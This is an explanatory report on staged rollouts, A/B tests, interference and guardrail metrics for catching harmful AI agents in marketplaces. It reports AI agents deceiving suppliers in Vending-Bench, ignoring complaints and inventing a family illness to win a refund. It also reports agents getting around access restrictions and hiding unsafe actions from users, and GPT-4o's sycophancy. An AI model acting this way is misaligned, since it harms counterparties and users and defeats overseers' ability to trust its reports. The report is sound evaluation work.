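# Detecting harmful agent behavior through staged rollouts in interconnected marketplaces

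## Canary releases, A/B tests and markets in which everyone interacts

In a staged rollout, a company releases a software change to a small share of its users, compares them with everyone else, and decides whether to widen the release, hold it or reverse it. If it widens the release, it repeats the comparison with the larger share. Software companies use this practice to find faults before they reach every customer. It is also an obvious way to test agents, meaning software that buys, sells, sets prices, bids or ranks goods in a market without a person approving each action.

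Comparing users who have an agent with users who don't is harder in a marketplace because the two groups affect each other. A buyer without an agent competes for the same stock as a buyer with one, and a seller who sets prices by hand can lose orders to a seller whose agent undercuts them. An agent can therefore harm people who don't have it, sometimes in ways that leave both groups with similar results. A company's ability to detect that harm depends on what it compares and how widely it has already released the agent.

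### The canary and its control

Engineers call the first small group to receive a change the canary, and the users who keep the old version the control. The term "canary" comes from mining. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) recounts that in 1913 the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking a caged canary into mines to detect dangerous gases.

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance for engineers, explains the method with a small web application that answers requests for data such as product prices. The engineers deliberately set a new version to fail 20% of requests and send it 5% of the traffic. As a result, 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% if everyone received the new version. The small share limits the damage but also hides the fault, because a 1% error rate across the whole service can look like ordinary background errors.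 When the engineers plot the two versions separately, they see that nearly all the failures come from the new one and roll it back.

An A/B test is an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B over the same period and compares the average outcomes. Google describes canarying as effectively A/B testing. Companies mostly run A/B tests to learn whether a change helps and canaries to learn whether it does damage, but the calculation is the same. Running both versions at once matters because usage changes so much over time. If engineers replaced the old version on a Monday and compared the new one with the weekend before, the result would mix the effect of the change with the difference between weekend and weekday customers. Random assignment also roughly balances out differences between users when the groups are large.

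Companies combine canary releases with A/B tests. *Safe Velocity* (2019), a case study of software deployment at Microsoft, describes how the company releases a change to successively larger audiences, called rings, and runs a controlled experiment in each. Google's chapter also recommends several stages. In the first and smallest, engineers should watch for the most obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests, and leave subtler measures until more users have the change. Much of this work is automated. Davidovič and Beyer describe a central Google service that evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data from the canary and the control, and it returns only a pass or fail.

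### What the comparison assumes

All of these comparisons assume that what happens to a unit depends only on whether that unit has the new version. A unit can be a buyer, a seller, a listing, a region or a period of time. Treated units have the new version and control units do not.

In the notation of potential outcomes, number the units from 1 to n, and let wᵢ be 1 if unit i has the new version and 0 if it does not. Let Yᵢ be the outcome for unit i, for example whether its request failed. In principle that outcome could depend on everybody's assignment, so the general form is Yᵢ(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ). The no-interference assumption reduces this to

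Yᵢ(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = Yᵢ(wᵢ).

Each unit then has only two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the change and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the company observes only one of them. But if it assigns the change at random, the average outcome among treated units is an unbiased estimate of the average Yᵢ(1) over all units, and the average among control units is an unbiased estimate of the average Yᵢ(0). The difference in means, treated minus control, estimates how much the average outcome would change if everyone moved from the old version to the new.

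In Google's price application, one customer's failed lookup does not make another customer's lookup fail, so a 20% failure rate in the canary is a fair forecast of the failure rate after a full release.

### One sold-out listing

Suppose Ann and Ben both want a lamp, and the only seller has one left. Without agents, each has an even chance of getting it. A company develops a shopping agent that checks out in a second, so a buyer with the agent always beats a buyer without one. The company assigns the agent to one of them at random, and Ann receives it. She gets the lamp, and Ben finds the listing sold out. The success rate is 100% among treated buyers and 0% among control buyers.

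If the company gives the agent to Ben as well, each of the two again has an even chance of getting the lamp, because there is still only one and someone must go without. The experiment would appear to show a gain of 100 percentage points, but releasing the agent to both would change nothing.

The assumption failed for Ben. His chance of getting the lamp fell from 50% to zero because Ann got the agent, even though his own assignment never changed. Statisticians call it interference when one unit's outcome depends on whether other units are treated. With interference, "the effect of the agent" can mean several things. Suppose Y(own, other) is a buyer's chance of getting the lamp, where "own" is 1 if that buyer has the agent and 0 if not, and "other" is the same for the rival. Then Y(0,0) = 0.5, Y(1,0) = 1, Y(0,1) = 0 and Y(1,1) = 0.5.

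| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Effect of treating one unit while all others stay as they are | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) = +0.5 |
| Spillover | Effect that treated units have on a given unit through the market, here on an untreated buyer | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = −0.5 |
| Full-rollout effect | Difference between a market where every unit is treated and one where none is | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = 0 |
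| Difference in means | Average outcome of treated units minus average outcome of control units | Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) = +1 |

The difference in means is twice the direct effect because it counts the same lamp as Ann's gain and again as Ben's loss. The full-rollout effect also splits into two parts:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)].

The first bracket is the direct effect, +0.5, which matters to a buyer deciding whether to adopt the agent while the rival has none. The second is the spillover on a buyer who already has the agent when the rival gets one too. It is −0.5, so the two cancel. A marketplace deciding whether to release the agent to everyone needs the full-rollout effect, which a simple canary does not measure when units interfere.

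### When canary and control worsen together

The lamp experiment made the agent look better than it was by making the control group worse off. If a fault harms both groups equally, the comparison can miss it. Engineers know this problem from ordinary software, where users aren't competing for goods. Google warns that canary and control may share back ends (the servers and databases behind the part that users see), networks and data stores, so a bad canary can damage the control too. Google also describes a less obvious route. The canary answers a customer's request, and the answer changes what the customer asks next. When that second request goes to the control, the control behaves differently even though nobody changed its code.

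Suppose a new version overloads a database that both versions use, and failures rise from 1% to 4% in each group. The difference in means is zero, so an automatic check that only compares the groups would let the release continue. Google's own service works this way. Davidovič and Beyer write that it answers the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" but is not meant to establish whether the system is healthy in absolute terms.

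Google's chapter therefore advises engineers to use absolute measures as well, such as a fixed target for the share of requests that must succeed. If the engineers in the database example capped failures at 2%, they would stop the release at once. Davidovič and Beyer describe another remedy for changes to the front end, the part that users see. Engineers serve the canary's traffic and ordinary traffic from separate back ends and compare the two, so that damage to the canary's back end shows up as a difference again.

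Neither remedy carries over easily to a marketplace. Google can run two back ends side by side, but a marketplace has one stock of each item and one pool of buyers. To get the same separation, it would have to divide its trade into parts that barely affect each other. Absolute measures are still useful and take little effort, but prices, refunds and complaints also change with the season and with demand. A limit high enough to avoid false alarms on a holiday weekend will miss a small rise in harm, and the spillover from a small canary usually has only a small effect on each person it reaches.

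### Agents in marketplaces in late 2026

Shopping agents, the most visible kind, find a product, fill in the forms and pay. Pricing agents set and change what a seller charges. Bidding agents decide how much to offer in auctions, including those for advertising space, and ranking agents choose which goods a shopper sees and in what order. All of them act on stock, prices or places near the top of the page, which other participants share.

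Shopping agents have grown very fast but still account for a tiny share of purchases. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agent-placed orders on the fraud-prevention company's merchant network over the Black Friday weekend ran at 197 times the level of the previous peak season. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025, which would put agents at about one dollar in 2,000. The treated share, the fraction of units in a market that have the new agent, is therefore close to zero for shopping agents in general. Observations from 2026 describe markets in which nearly every rival is a person, so they provide little direct evidence about markets full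 of agents.

Canary releases work well for catching many of the agent faults found so far. Visa had 22 agents make 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask the right questions. These errors are frequent and affect the agent's own user, so a modest trial is enough to find them. Retailers run such trials. Home Depot, for example, extended its AI shopping assistant to all of its stores in August 2026 after a limited trial.

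A few products place most of the agent orders. Meta's Muse agent, introduced in September 2026, placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, followed by Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. If Meta updated Muse for all its users at once, it would change the behavior of the agent that places more than half of those orders.

Who can run an experiment on an agent depends on who controls its release. A marketplace platform is in the strongest position because it can randomize its own pricing or ranking agent across sellers, buyers, listings, regions or hours, and it has records of the people who did not get the agent. The maker of a shopping agent can randomize only among its own customers. Meta could give a new version of Muse to 1% of users and learn whether they were satisfied, but it would have no record of a buyer like Ben, who lost the lamp and does not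 use Muse. A seller can turn on a pricing agent for only some of its listings, but it sees only its own orders.

Platforms have less control over agents that come from outside. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), while Shopify welcomed it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). A platform that admits an outside agent must also recognize the agent's orders before it can use them in any comparison. In late November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through stores' ordinary pages, where an agent browses and pays much as a person would. The other 20% used protocols that give the agent direct access to the store's checkout.

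### A marketplace with 20,000 sellers

This section applies each design to the same invented marketplace, which has 20,000 sellers who each receive 50 orders a day, or 1,000,000 orders in total. The platform has built a new pricing agent that sets prices without asking the seller. At present, 1 order in 10,000 ends in serious harm, such as a buyer paying many times the usual price, so there are about 100 serious harms a day. The platform first releases the agent to 200 randomly chosen sellers, a 1% canary that receives 10,000 orders a day. Even if the agent were harmless, an average of one of those orders a day would end in serious harm.

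Now suppose that the agent would double the harm in the whole market if every seller had it. It might overcharge the buyers of the sellers who use it, or it might price goods too low and sell out, so that later buyers pay an extreme price to another seller who still has stock. The table gives the expected number of serious harms a day, assuming that the extra harm grows in proportion to the number of agents and that, during the canary, all the extra harm from selling out occurs outside the 200 sellers.

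| Situation | Canary sellers (10,000 orders) | All other sellers (990,000 orders) | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 1% canary, harm on the agent's own orders | 2 | 99 | 101 |
| 1% canary, harm on other sellers' orders | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Full rollout, in either case | 2 | 198 | 200 |

If the harm affects the agent's own orders, the canary's rate is double the control's, and the platform can detect the problem by collecting enough orders. If the harm affects other sellers' orders, the canary's rate stays at 1 per 10,000 while the control's rises to about 1.01. Judged by the difference in means, the agent then looks slightly safer than the control, even though it would cause 100 additional serious harms a day at full rollout. Measuring total harms across the market would help little at this stage, because the daily total rises only from 100 to 101, far less than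 it varies by chance from day to day.

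## Stating the harm and choosing the signals

In the marketplace with 20,000 sellers, a pricing agent that would double serious harm at full rollout either doubles the rate of serious harm in the canary or leaves it unchanged, depending on whose orders go wrong. Before a release, a platform therefore has to state who could be hurt and how. Those details determine which records it needs and whether comparing treated and control units can show the harm.

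### Four places where harm can land

Harm to the agent's own user is the easiest to detect. If a shopping agent overlooks the cheaper of two identical products, buyers with the agent pay more than buyers without it, and the difference in mean price paid has the correct sign.

Harm to outsiders (rivals, suppliers and buyers who don't have the agent) can instead make the treated group look better off in the comparison. For example, a purchasing agent that invents a competing bid to push down a supplier's price saves its user money at the supplier's expense.

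Market-wide harm affects both treated and control units. If many buyers' agents accept the first offer they receive, sellers gain more by answering quickly than by charging less. Prices then rise, and people who shop without an agent face the same increase.

Any of these people can suffer rare and severe harm. For example, an agent might reveal an illness in the user's family to win a refund once in thousands of orders, so a small canary may not contain a single case.

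| Where the harm lands | What treated minus control tends to show | What the platform needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own user | Treated units do worse | Prices paid, unsuitable purchases and complaints on treated orders |
| Outsiders | Treated units do better, or no difference | Outcomes for suppliers, rivals and other buyers |
| The whole market | Little or no difference | Totals for whole markets with and without the agent |
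| A few people, severely | The right direction on average, but few or no cases | Each individual case, with the agent's full record |

To measure harm to outsiders, a platform should count false product claims rather than lost sales, because rivals also lose sales in ordinary competition. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 25% of their experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Competing products lost that share, but the platform should object only if the new description is false.

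### What agents have done in test marketplaces

Allouah and colleagues also measured mistakes that cost the agent's own user money. They built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, shuffled the positions and asked language models to buy one. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. GPT-4.1, a later model, failed about 9% of the time when one price was slightly lower. Because newer models made fewer errors, these rates probably overstate the problem in late 2026, but position on the page still influences agents. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first option they saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. Errors this frequent show up quickly in a canary if the platform records prices and product positions.

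Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side of a trade has a better agent. The company let agents running its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees without asking the employees to approve deals. In two of four parallel versions of the market, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Among items that sold at least twice across the four versions, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents.

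If a company introduced Opus as an upgrade in such a market, part of its users' gain would come from people whose agents had not changed. Those people might never complain. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, so a company relying on the survey would have missed the loss that appeared in the sales records. The participants were volunteers from one office with $100 each to spend, so the price gaps may differ elsewhere.

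Agents have also harmed suppliers by deceiving them. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the evaluation company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make money from a vending machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs per model and four games in which all three competed at the same location. The models did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $14,428 in its solo runs, the highest average of the three. A company that looked only at profits would have chosen GPT-6 Sol without learning of the suppliers' losses.

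*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers ordered from agents for up to 300 businesses. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in one setting. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare (the total value customers received minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

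In that simulation, neither the agents nor the market adapted to earlier outcomes. Real sellers would respond, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that their price changes could cancel the gains consumers get when agents choose better products. A software update can also shift sales across a whole market. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares changed substantially and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. If most buyers used that agent, some sellers would suddenly lose orders without changing their goods or prices.

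Severe harms are harder to study because they often depend on unusual situations. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude agents ran small shops in the company's offices. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the shopkeeper agent and its manager agent were ready to accept. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

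Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) asked six assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. The researchers intercepted all outgoing messages and had simulated recipients answer them. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to a member of parliament's office. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organizations that the user's mother was ill and falsely blamed her illness for the late request.

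In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents computer tasks and simulated harmless faults, such as missing files and web pages that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent responded with at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as getting around an access restriction or emailing strangers. In half of these cases, the agent did not report the unsafe behavior to the user. The agents were not shopping agents, and the 64.9% applies only to runs with a fault. If similar faults affected 1 order in 6,500 and a shopping agent reacted the same way, about 1 order in 10,000 would involve an unsafe action.

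These tests help a platform decide what to look for, but they are poor at predicting how often it will happen. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, tested a simpler simulation at Amazon, in which a language model played the customers in 67 past marketing experiments. The simulated results supported the same decision as the real ones in 41% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. The simulation also overestimated the size of the effects. Adjusting it with customers' earlier behavior reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the experiments, but a platform has no such history for a kind of agent it has never released.

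### Turning a harm into an event

"The agent overcharges buyers" is too vague to count, so the platform in the 20,000-seller marketplace could record an event whenever a buyer pays more than three times the item's median price over the previous 30 days. It should apply the same rule to every order, with or without the agent, so it also records extreme prices charged by sellers who price by hand.

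Action logs provide much of the data for such rules. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, logs every tool call its customer-support agents make, with the inputs, outputs and errors. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program, such as one to reissue a bank card. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) recommends building this record before writing the agent's instructions. A marketplace log can show that an agent set a price of $400, but not whether the product matched its description or what the agent wrote to a supplier by outside email.

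The platform should divide each count of harm by the number of orders and also track the orders themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which every business lost money. The businesses run by GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 on average, and sold nothing. An agent that sells nothing overcharges no buyers, so it would rank as the safest on a raw count of harms.

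Refunds and complaints cover harms that no rule anticipated, but only when people notice that something went wrong. The number of refunds also depends on which agent handles the complaints. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in an earlier Vending-Bench run, Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. With that agent in charge, refunds could fall while harm rose. In Project Vend, refunds tripled after Anthropic added a manager agent to impose discipline on the shopkeeper, because the manager approved refunds in place of discounts, which fell by about 80%. A platform can avoid some of this confusion by recording each complaint before an agent responds and counting refund requests separately from refunds paid.

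Complaints also arrive late. Suppose that 20% of harmed buyers complain within two days and the rest within a month. If the agent doubles the harm on its own orders, Monday's 10,000 canary orders include two serious harms on average, but by Wednesday the platform has received only 0.4 complaints. A batch of 10,000 control orders from a month earlier has produced one complaint. An analyst comparing the two would conclude that the agent had reduced harm by 60%. The analyst should instead compare orders from the same days after the same waiting period. On Wednesday that gives 0.4 complaints against 0.2, which is the correct ratio but very little data. Google's automated canary check, which can run on five minutes of data, is suited to crashes and failed requests rather than harms that people report weeks later.

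### When false alarms outnumber the harm

Some harms appear only in what an agent writes. People cannot read a million transcripts a day, so companies use a language model as a judge to flag suspicious ones. Jha and colleagues used one to sort their agents' actions into 13 types of unsafe behavior and let it refer uncertain cases to people. Gupta and colleagues require minimum agreement between human reviewers before trusting an automated judge.

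Suppose the marketplace's judge flags 90% of the orders that end in serious harm and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the expected daily numbers for the whole market at the present level of harm and at twice that level.

| Orders per day | Present harm | Twice the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,999 | 9,998 |
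| All flagged | 10,089 | 10,178 |

At the present level of harm, only 90 of the 10,089 flagged orders are harmful, or about 1 in 112. If harm doubled, the number of flags would rise by less than 1%. For half the flags to be correct, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

The usual test of a judge can hide this problem. Cohen's κ, one of the measures that Gupta and colleagues describe, corrects agreement for chance:

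κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They give 0.8 as an example of high agreement. If the company tests its judge against a perfectly accurate human reviewer on a set of transcripts that is half harmful, pₒ is 0.945, pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.89. On live orders, where 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the same judge agrees with the reviewer 99% of the time, but κ is only about 0.02 because a judge that never flagged anything would agree even more often.

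False alarms distort a comparison more when their rate differs between the two groups. It may differ because a new agent writes differently from an old one, and Gupta and colleagues warn that language-model judges have systematic biases, including one related to answer length. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate is 1.1% on the new agent's transcripts and 1% on the control's. In a canary with 10,000 orders a day, the difference adds 10 false flags a day, while a true doubling of harm on the agent's own orders adds 0.9 genuine ones.

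A small canary makes human review easier. Its 10,000 orders a day produce about 101 flags, few enough for people to read all of them and a random sample of flags from the control. Reviewers who don't know which group an order came from can remove most of the false alarms. They would then confirm about 0.9 harmful orders a day in the canary if the agent adds no harm and 1.8 if it doubles the harm, so the platform would still need many days of data to tell the two cases apart.

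### Making the release prove it is safe enough

Once a platform can count a harm, it needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. Let δ be the harm rate among treated units minus the rate among control units. An ordinary test for deterioration assumes that δ is zero or less and stops the release only if there is strong evidence against that assumption. An agent tested on ten orders will almost always pass, because ten orders rarely provide that much evidence.

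A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The platform first chooses a margin m, the largest increase in harm it would accept. The test assumes that δ is at least m, and the release continues only if the data reject that assumption. To check this, the platform calculates an upper confidence limit for δ and confirms that the limit is below m. A measure that must not worsen by more than its margin is called a guardrail metric.

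Suppose the marketplace sets the margin m at 0.5 per 10,000 orders, which would mean 50 additional serious harms a day at full rollout. After one day, the canary has 1 serious harm in 10,000 orders, and the control has 99 in 990,000. The rates are identical, so a deterioration test finds no significant difference. But the one-sided 95% upper limit on the canary's true rate is 4.7 per 10,000. If the analyst treats the control's rate as known, δ could be as high as 3.7 per 10,000, more than seven times the margin, so the guardrail holds the release.

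Research on sponsored recommendations has produced a similar result. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarizes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which persuasion by a chatbot made people much more likely to choose sponsored e-books than placement in search results did. Given a choice between keeping the book and taking $1, persuaded participants were not significantly less likely to keep it. This does not establish that they were equally well off, which would require setting the largest acceptable decline in advance and ruling out anything larger.

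Spotify combines tests of four types of metric in a single release decision, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) explain in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Success metrics are those the company wants to improve, and guardrail metrics must pass a non-inferiority test. Deterioration metrics must not become significantly worse, and quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether the two groups have the planned sizes. In one of their examples, minutes of music played is the success metric and minutes of podcasts played is the guardrail, because people might listen to more music and fewer podcasts. Both are also deterioration metrics, as is the share of users whose app crashes. A marketplace could use completed orders as its success metric and serious harms per 10,000 orders as a guardrail.

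If an improvement in any one of four success metrics is enough to justify a release, testing all four raises the risk that at least one will appear to improve by chance. The company can keep the overall risk at 5% by testing each metric at 1.25%. Guardrails don't need this adjustment because a release must pass all of them. A release that breaches one guardrail's margin can go ahead only if it wrongly passes that guardrail's test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other guardrails there are.

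Adding guardrails instead increases the risk of blocking a harmless release. Suppose a company has five guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing a harmless release. If the results are independent, the release passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Raising each chance to 96% keeps the overall risk of a mistaken block to at most 20%, but requires more data. A platform that adds a guardrail for every conceivable harm will therefore reject many good agents or wait a long time for results.

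A non-inferiority test is also flawed if the underlying comparison is flawed. For example, a pricing agent that harms only other sellers' buyers would pass the guardrail, given enough data. To catch harm to outsiders or the whole market, the platform has to change which units it compares before it relies on a margin.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also miss a harm because it has no metric for it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

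OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The company ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the experts said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

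The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. It later said this signal can favor agreeable answers and had probably contributed to the problem. In the A/B test, OpenAI then counted the same kind of rating as evidence of quality, so an answer that pleased a user but harmed them could improve the result. A larger test would have measured the same approval more precisely. Marketplace agents raise a similar risk if their makers train them on sales or customer ratings and then use those figures to judge whether the agents are safe to release.

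OpenAI also found that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems even when A/B results looked good. It would accept indirect measurements or expert judgment as grounds for a block, so a concern like the one its testers raised in April could stop a release without a metric for it.

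## How shared inventory, prices and rankings distort the comparison

A harmful agent can pass a guardrail that uses the right metric and plenty of data, because the difference between the treated and control groups leaves out effects common to both. In a marketplace, an agent can affect both groups because sellers and buyers share stock, prices, places in the rankings and often the data used to train the agents. A simple linear model gives the size and direction of the resulting error.

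### A linear model of the error

Let d be 1 for a seller with the agent and 0 for a seller without it, and let s be the treated share of the market. Suppose that a seller's rate of serious harm is

outcome = a + βd + γs.

Here a is the harm rate in a market without agents, β is the direct effect, and γ is the spillover, measured as the change in every seller's harm rate when the treated share rises from 0 to 1.

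At any treated share s, treated sellers have an average rate of a + β + γs and control sellers a rate of a + γs. The difference in means is therefore

(a + β + γs) − (a + γs) = β.

A full rollout gives every seller the agent and also raises s from 0 to 1, so it changes the harm rate by

(a + β + γ) − a = β + γ.

The comparison is off by γ. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this error, and neither does enlarging the canary, because the difference in means is still β when half the sellers have the agent.

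The table applies the model to the marketplace with 20,000 sellers. In every row, a full rollout would double the current rate of 1 serious harm per 10,000 orders, adding 100 harms a day. The last column gives the number the platform would predict if it applied the canary's result to the whole market. Rates are per 10,000 orders.

| Case | β | γ | Canary rate (1% treated) | Control rate | Predicted extra harms a day |
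|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | +2 | −1 | 2.99 | 0.99 | 200 |
| Equal signs | +0.4 | +0.6 | 1.406 | 1.006 | 40 |
| Spillover only | 0 | +1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Direct benefit, harmful spillover | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0.515 | 1.015 | −50 |

When β is positive and γ is negative, the canary overstates the harm. This could happen if the agent attracts orders for scarce goods that other sellers would sometimes have overpriced too. Some of the harm in the canary would then otherwise have occurred in the control.

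When both are positive, the canary understates the harm. For example, the agent might overcharge its own buyers while rivals copy some of its prices. With the earlier margin of 0.5 per 10,000, a guardrail with enough data would pass this agent because the measured difference is 0.4, even though the full-rollout effect is 1, twice the margin.

When β is zero and γ is positive, the canary and the control worsen by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the harm at any sample size. If β is negative, the agent looks protective. A platform that saw the rates in the last row would probably speed up the release.

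In a small market, s must be the share of a seller's rivals who have the agent. If a fixed number of the n sellers are treated, each treated seller has one fewer treated rival than each control seller, so the difference in means becomes β − γ/(n − 1). The example of two buyers and the last lamp fits this formula exactly, since β was +0.5 and γ was −0.5, which gives a difference of 1 and a full-rollout effect of 0. The correction is negligible among 20,000 sellers who all compete with each other, but it can matter if only four of them sell a particular kettle, because those four form their own small market.

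### Stock that one buyer takes from another

*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) points out that when a customer books a treated listing, no later customer, treated or not, can book it until it becomes available again. A change that helps treated customers book more often therefore lowers the control group's booking rate through shared inventory, as happened with Ann and Ben's lamp.

Johari, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, worked out how much shared inventory distorts the comparison at different levels of supply. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, look at some of the available listings, and book one or leave. A booked listing is unavailable for a time and then returns.

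Suppose a new feature makes every listing 25% more attractive, roughly the increase in one of their examples. If customers greatly outnumber available listings, somebody books each listing almost as soon as it becomes available again. Total bookings then depend on how quickly listings become available, so giving everyone the feature adds almost no bookings. But in an experiment that randomizes which customers get the feature, those with it still book about 25% more often than those without it, because they reach the scarce listings first.

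If listings are plentiful, customers rarely get in each other's way, and comparing treated and control customers gives an accurate estimate. Randomizing listings fails in this case because each customer chooses between treated and control listings, so a booking gained by one is often lost by another. Johari and colleagues proved that if a change makes every listing more attractive to every customer, any error overstates the effect, whether customers or listings are randomized. This is because treated units face less competition than they would after a full rollout, and control units face more than they would if nobody had the change.

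The same shortage can hide a serious harm. Suppose kettles usually cost $40 and a pricing agent lists them for $20. Its stock sells out by noon, and in the afternoon the only kettles left belong to a seller who doesn't use the agent and charges $150. Each order at that price counts as a serious harm because it is more than three times the usual price. All of these orders are in the control group, while the agent's buyers paid half the usual price. In the linear model, β is zero or negative and γ is positive.

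### Buyers who switch and rivals who follow

Prices can distort a comparison in two opposite ways. If some sellers charge more, buyers may switch to the others, which widens the measured difference between the two groups. If the other sellers copy the new price, the difference shrinks.

*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) analyzes the first of these. A platform might sell 100 units from each of two equal groups of similar products, at a price of $10 and a cost of $5 per unit. If raising all prices by 1% reduced sales by 1.5%, each group would sell 98.5 units at a margin of $5.10, and its profit would rise from $500 to $502.35.

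Now the platform raises the price in one group only. Sales in that group fall by 2% because some buyers leave the market and others switch to the cheaper group. Sales in the cheaper group rise by 0.5%. The treated group earns 98 × $5.10 = $499.80 and the control earns 100.5 × $5 = $502.50. The experiment shows a $2.70 loss from a change that would bring a $2.35 gain.

As with the lamp, the difference in means double-counts every buyer who switches. Johari and colleagues derived a condition for the wrong sign when half the products are treated and the price change is small. Let p be the price, c the cost, e the percentage change in demand when all prices rise by 1%, and x the percentage change in control demand when only treated prices rise by 1%. A price rise that would increase profit looks unprofitable if

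2x > p/(p − c) + e > 0.

In the example, 2x is 1 and the middle term is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. In their model of a market with limited stock, the error was the same at every treated share, so limiting the canary to 1% does not reduce it. Using published estimates of costs and demand, they also found that wrong signs were plausible in every US Airbnb market they examined.

A platform that compared pricing agents by profit could therefore favor the one that charges too little. Switching has a milder consequence when an agent overcharges. Buyers who can see a cheaper kettle avoid the agent's price, so the canary harms fewer of them than a full rollout would, when the cheaper kettle is gone.

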